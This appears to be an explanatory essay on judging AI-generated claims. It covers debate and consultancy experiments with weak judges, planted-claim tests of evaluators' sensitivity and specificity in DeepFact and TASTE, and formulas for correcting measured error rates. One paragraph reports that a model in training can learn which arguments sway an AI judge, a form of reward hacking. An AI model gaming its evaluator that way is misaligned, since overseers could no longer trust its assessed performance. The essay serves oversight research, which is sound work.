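*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with open consultancy, which is harder to beat. A strong model solved a programming or logic problem and defended its solution. In debates, a critic then agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The judge could see the whole problem and the solution.

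The critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected right solutions about as often as it did without the critic. For the critic to help, it had to be better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions, and the judge had to check what the critic said. For example, a useful critic might supply an input on which a program fails, and the judge could work through it. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's objection without testing it. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

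Further rounds of argument did not measurably improve on the critic's first verdict. But *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which examines training on an AI judge's verdicts, found that extra rounds helped, especially with a weak judge. A model trained with a weakened judge and a rebuttal after the critic's attack was nearly as accurate as one trained with the standard judge and no rebuttal. The results may differ because a model in training can learn which arguments sway the judge, so the judge needs more protection.

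### Why the results differ

The table compares the experiments with human judges.

| Experiment | Single adviser right | Accuracy with one adviser | Accuracy with both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | 50% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | 50% | 49% | 58% |
| Recchia and colleagues, first study | 75% | 69% | 73% |

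Hearing both sides was worth about 10 points in each of the first four rows, but only 4 in the last. How often the single adviser was right explains much of this. By the COVID-19 study's figures for truthful and untruthful consultants, if the consultant is right with probability b, people's accuracy is

0.84b + 0.37(1 − b)

This gives about 60% when b is 0.5 and 72% when b is 0.75. Consultancy exceeds debate's 70.1% once the consultant is right about 70% of the time.

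The calculation assumes that people would respond to a more reliable consultant in the same way, and the first study by Recchia and colleagues suggests that they might. Its participants answered correctly about 82% of the time when the model's direct answer was right, and in 72 of 192 cases (37.5%) when it was wrong. These figures are very close to those from the COVID-19 study, so people were about as bad at catching errors in both experiments, although one had fewer errors to catch. Debate could still be the better choice for someone who would lose a lot by accepting a false claim, because a consultant's overall reliability doesn't help on the questions it gets wrong.

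Verified quotations probably explain some of the difference between the first two rows and the others, although the questions differed too. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the story, which suggests debaters help partly by finding evidence. Debate may therefore help with Halvik's proof if a critic can point to a line that divides by zero and the reader can check it. It can do little for his letter if neither side can quote a document, because the reader would then be comparing two plausible stories.

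The judge's prior knowledge also matters. A judge who knows nothing about a story can gain a lot from hearing about it, while one who can research the question independently may not need the AI system. A judge's own knowledge can also make a method look better than it is, as it may have done in the 2022 experiment, and that advantage would disappear on questions that only the model can answer.

Finally, the judges in the story debates did not know which answer the AI system would have given on its own, whereas the freelancers did, and their later research made them more confident in that answer. Recchia and colleagues warn that even a belief about what a model would say could bias a judge before any debate begins. Someone reading a finished AI text always knows the model's answer, but can estimate how likely a claim is before reading the model's argument for it, then ask for the strongest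 argument for each side in a new conversation that doesn't reveal the original answer.

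## Measuring evaluators with planted claims

Suppose a reader sends Halvik's proof to a mathematician, who replies that it is sound. If she approves 95% of sound proofs and 5% of faulty ones, her approval multiplies the odds that the proof is sound by 19. If she instead approves 60% of faulty ones, her approval multiplies those odds by only 1.6. Her reply is the same in both cases, so the reader needs to know her error rates to tell how strongly it supports the proof.

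The sensitivity of an evaluator, human or program, is the share of bad claims it catches, and its specificity is the share of good claims it passes. An evaluator that passes every claim has a specificity of 100% but a sensitivity of zero.

Measuring the two rates requires claims whose correct verdicts are already known. Researchers can plant such claims among ordinary ones, so that the evaluator treats them all alike. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model*, Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a long-outdated model, to review a table of information that a person had copied from ten documents. The model considered the table accurate and suggested minor changes. The researchers then planted 39 errors, such as wrong publication dates and entries in the wrong row. When told to compare the table carefully with the documents, the model caught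 two of them. Its earlier approval was therefore almost worthless as evidence that the table was accurate, even though the table was accurate as far as a second human reviewer could tell.

### How DeepFact tested specialists

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) planted claims in long research reports written by AI systems. They recruited PhD students in five fields, including public health and control theory. Each student proposed six research questions in an area where they had published as first author. AI systems wrote reports on the questions, and each student chose the three reports they felt most confident checking. The students then judged about 40 sentences per report. The selection favored sentences that were important to the report or that an automatic verifier had doubted.

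To make realistic false claims, the researchers first studied how real reports go wrong. They found errors in collecting sources (such as crediting a finding to the wrong paper), in analysis (such as reversing cause and effect) and in generalization (such as leaving out a qualification). They then introduced these kinds of errors into genuine sentences. This took much less expertise than checking a sentence from scratch, because they only had to confirm that their change had made the sentence false.

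The supported claims were sentences that had a citation and made one narrow claim, such as a particular statistic. A language model, and then a person, checked that the cited source supported each sentence.

The researchers intended planted claims to make up 25% of the items. The finished test set has 621 sentences, of which 120 are altered and 23 are planted supported claims. The students judged only 60.8% of the planted claims correctly, even though they knew that there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them. When the researchers later revealed these claims, the students agreed with 99.3% of the intended verdicts. A faulty answer key is therefore unlikely to explain the low score, although it is easier to agree that a sentence is wrong once the error has been pointed out.

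### What the 60.8% leaves out

A score of 60.8% means 87 of 143 verdicts were correct. Someone who marked every planted claim as unsupported would have scored 84%, because 84% of the claims were unsupported.

The score also combines sensitivity and specificity. If the students passed all 23 supported claims, they caught 64 of the 120 altered ones, or 53%. If they passed none, they caught 87, or 73%. Their sensitivity was therefore between 53% and 73%, but their specificity could have been anywhere from 0% to 100%.

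The experiment also doesn't show how often specialists are right about ordinary sentences. Only 27% of the sentences the researchers left unaltered were unsupported. If students caught 53% of the unsupported sentences in that mix and accepted every supported one, they would be right 87% of the time. The experiment is strong evidence that specialists miss many errors, but weaker evidence that their verdicts are wrong 39% of the time in general.

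Two evaluators with unimpressive scores on the finished benchmark erred in different ways. SAFE was right on 56% of the sentences and GPT-Researcher, a research agent, on 69%. SAFE passed only 41% of the supported sentences, while GPT-Researcher passed 99%. The other published figures imply that SAFE caught about four fifths of the unsupported sentences and GPT-Researcher less than a third.

### Revising disputed labels

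Huang and colleagues then used AI agents to improve the specialists' labels, in a procedure they call Audit-then-Score. An agent judges every claim. If it disagrees with the current label, it must give its evidence and reasoning. The specialist compares this with the case for the existing label and changes the label if the agent's case is stronger. The researchers score the agent only after this review. They ran three rounds, with a stronger agent each time.

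| Stage | Planted claims labeled correctly |
|---|---|
| Specialists alone | 60.8% |
| After the first agent | 80.4% |
| After the second agent | 85.3% |
| After the third agent | 90.9% |

In the first round, the agent was right about 40 of the 56 planted claims that the specialists had got wrong, and the specialists accepted 32 of its corrections. Both had been wrong about the other 16, and none of those labels improved. The agent was also wrong about 23 claims that the specialists had got right, and it misled them on four of these. The 16 shared errors are close to the 15 or so expected if the agent and the specialists had made their mistakes independently, which helps explain why the reviews worked so well.

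The three rounds together took about a third of the specialists' total time, because there were fewer disputes each time. But every round involved an agent, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the specialists would have improved just by looking again.

Incorrect benchmark labels lower the scores of good verifiers and shrink the measured differences between verifiers. If 60.8% of a benchmark's labels are right, a perfect verifier scores 60.8%. A verifier that is right 80% of the time, with errors independent of the label errors, scores about 56%, so a real difference of 20 points is measured as about 4.

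Older benchmarks have faulty labels too. In SciFact, a set of scientific claims labeled by experts, the researchers' verifier disagreed with 29 of 188 labels. In 12 of those cases, the evidence supplied with the claim did not justify the label. In one, the experts had accepted the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer. The evidence showed no convincing link for common variants of the gene, but it also showed that a rare variant was more frequent among women with breast cancer, and earlier research had tied that variant to a higher risk.

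However, Huang and colleagues re-examined only the disagreements. If the verifier and the label were both wrong, the verifier was still marked correct, so the review could raise its score but not lower it. Audit-then-Score has a similar weakness, since nobody disputes an error that the agent shares. The labels may also drift toward the habits of the agents that help write them. To limit this, Huang and colleagues plan to bring the experts back whenever revisions have changed more than 5% of the verdicts. Planted claims are a more independent check, because their verdicts were fixed before any agent saw them.

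### Correcting a measured error rate

Once an evaluator's sensitivity and specificity are known, they can be used to correct the evaluator's estimate of how many claims are bad. The claims that an evaluator flags include bad ones correctly caught and good ones wrongly flagged, so

measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

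Suppose an evaluator with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85 flags 18.75% of claims. The true rate of bad claims is then (0.1875 − 0.15) / (0.90 − 0.15), or 5%. Out of 2,000 claims, 100 would be bad, and the evaluator would flag 90 of them along with 285 of the 1,900 good claims. About three quarters of its 375 flags would be false alarms. The citation audit that first reported 17.0% had a worse version of this problem. A pass from this evaluator is much more reliable than a flag, since only 10 of the 1,625 claims that pass are bad.

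The correction becomes unstable when errors are rare. The table shows what happens if the sensitivity is 0.90 but the specificity differs slightly from what the team believes.

| Specificity | True rate if 18.75% are flagged | True rate if 45% are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | Below zero | 37% |
| 0.83 | 2.4% | 38% |
| 0.85 | 5.0% | 40% |
| 0.87 | 7.5% | 42% |
| 0.89 | 9.8% | 43% |

When few claims are bad, most flags come from good claims, so a small error in the specificity has a large effect on the estimate. The true value can't be negative, so a negative estimate means that at least one of the inputs is off, if only by chance.

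A team that measures a specificity of 0.85 on 100 planted good claims has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. That error alone makes the estimate of 5% uncertain by about plus or minus 9 points. Reducing the uncertainty to 2 points would take about 2,000 planted good claims. DeepFact's 23 supported claims were far too few for this purpose.

If someone can determine whether flagged claims are bad, checking a sample of them is more efficient. Suppose an expert examines 100 of the 375 flagged claims and finds that 24 are bad. The team can infer that about 90 of the 375 are bad, then divide by the sensitivity of 0.90 to estimate 100 bad claims in the whole collection. This again gives 5%, but with a margin of error under 2 percentage points if the sensitivity is accurate.

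### When preferences stand in for the truth

Some judgments have no agreed answer. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models could judge proposals for AI safety research, using experienced researchers' preferences as the answer key. Ten researchers scored proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then selected 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was strongly confident and had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale.

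The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal in 60% of the pairs at the highest reasoning setting and 48% at a low one. Guessing would get 50%, and other researchers would get an estimated 77%. The other models did no better than chance.

With only 92 pairs, the margin of error for Fable 5 is at least 10 points. Its score also combines very different results on two kinds of pair. According to a version of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong, it was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. This implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Models tended to favor the proposal that answered the question more directly, despite instructions not to focus on that.

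The 77% for humans applies only to pairs chosen because one researcher had a clear preference. Before any discussion or filtering, researchers agreed on 53% of pairs. A commenter on LessWrong objected that the researchers had discussed their judgments, while the models had not. One of the paper's authors accepted that it might be fairer to say models did worse than pairs of researchers who had discussed their judgments.

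An evaluator can agree with experts and still be wrong. In the recorded discussions, 17% of disagreements arose because somebody had misread a proposal, and 21% arose because the researchers weighed qualities such as importance and novelty differently. Only the misreadings are clearly mistakes. A team could test for mistakes more directly by planting a defect in a sound proposal, for example by removing a necessary control group, and seeing whether evaluators prefer the original. This would not show whether they can tell which of two sound proposals is more important.

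### A test that a small team could run

A newsroom or hospital department could test its own evaluators as follows.

1. Check some of the AI system's claims thoroughly, and list the kinds of error it really makes.
2. Take claims that a specialist has confirmed, and change one detail in each to produce errors of those kinds. Keep the length and tone the same. If the text repeats the detail elsewhere, change it there too, or the evaluator may notice the contradiction without checking a source. A second person should confirm that each altered claim is wrong.
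3. Choose good claims that are about as difficult, and reword them lightly so that signs of editing don't give away the false ones. (DeepFact's supported claims were unaltered and unusually narrow, which may have made them easier to recognize.)
4. Mix the planted claims with ordinary ones. Tell the evaluators that the test exists, but not how many claims are planted or which ones. If bad claims are rare in practice, keep them rare in the test, because people who expect many errors may flag more.
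5. Give experts and non-experts the same claims, sources and time. Nobody should see anyone else's verdicts, and whoever scores the verdicts should not know which group they came from.
6. Calculate sensitivity separately for each kind of error, and count "undecided" verdicts separately.
7. Remove the planted errors before anyone uses the text, and write new ones for the next test.

The results might look like this. The numbers are invented.

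| Claims | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dates or numbers caught | 27 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| Findings credited to the wrong study caught | 24 of 30 | 22 of 30 |
| Missing qualifications caught | 18 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Good claims passed | 108 of 120 | 96 of 120 |

This team could let non-experts check the dates and numbers, and have the experts check only the qualifications. Thirty claims of each kind give only a rough measurement, since a score of 24 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 63% to 90%.

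Overall sensitivity depends on the mix of errors. Experts caught 77% of all the planted errors and non-experts caught 61%. But if 80% of the system's real errors are missing qualifications and each of the other two kinds makes up 10%, the same results imply that experts would catch 65% and non-experts only 35%. The team should therefore weight the rates by how common each kind of error is in practice before using the correction formula.

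DeepFact had no group of non-experts, so it can't show how much the students' training helped. In an earlier pilot, people took longer and made more errors when they checked reports even slightly outside their specialty, such as when a specialist in one method of training language models checked a report on models that search for documents. This suggests that expertise is narrow, so a fair comparison should use experts on the exact subject of the text.

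### Whether planted errors resemble natural ones

Planted errors may be easier to catch than natural ones, because someone who knows the truth has deliberately changed it, whereas a model's own error usually fits the rest of what it has written. If an evaluator caught 90% of planted errors but only 60% of natural ones, the true error rate in the earlier example would be 8.3% instead of 5%.

The detector that Wen and colleagues tested did little better than guessing once the flaws were no longer deliberate. Specificity can also change, as it did for GPT-5.2 when the reference lists came from real papers instead of being artificial.

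Planted errors can also be harder to detect than natural ones. DeepFact's low score is difficult to interpret because the researchers wrote the false claims to be deceptive. When the planted errors are easy, a low score is more informative than a high one, because a model that overlooks entries in the wrong row is unlikely to notice a missing qualification.

A team can partly test the objection by having two people check the same ordinary claims independently. Suppose the first finds 30 real errors, the second finds 20, and 15 are on both lists. The first person caught 15 of the 20 errors the second person found, which suggests a sensitivity of 75%. If the first person also caught 95% of the planted errors, the planted errors were probably too easy. Even 75% may be too high, because both people are likely to find the obvious errors and miss the subtle ones.

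The team can also save natural errors that complaints or published corrections later reveal, and plant them in future tests. These are more realistic than invented errors, but the set will lack errors that nobody has noticed yet, which may be the hardest to catch.
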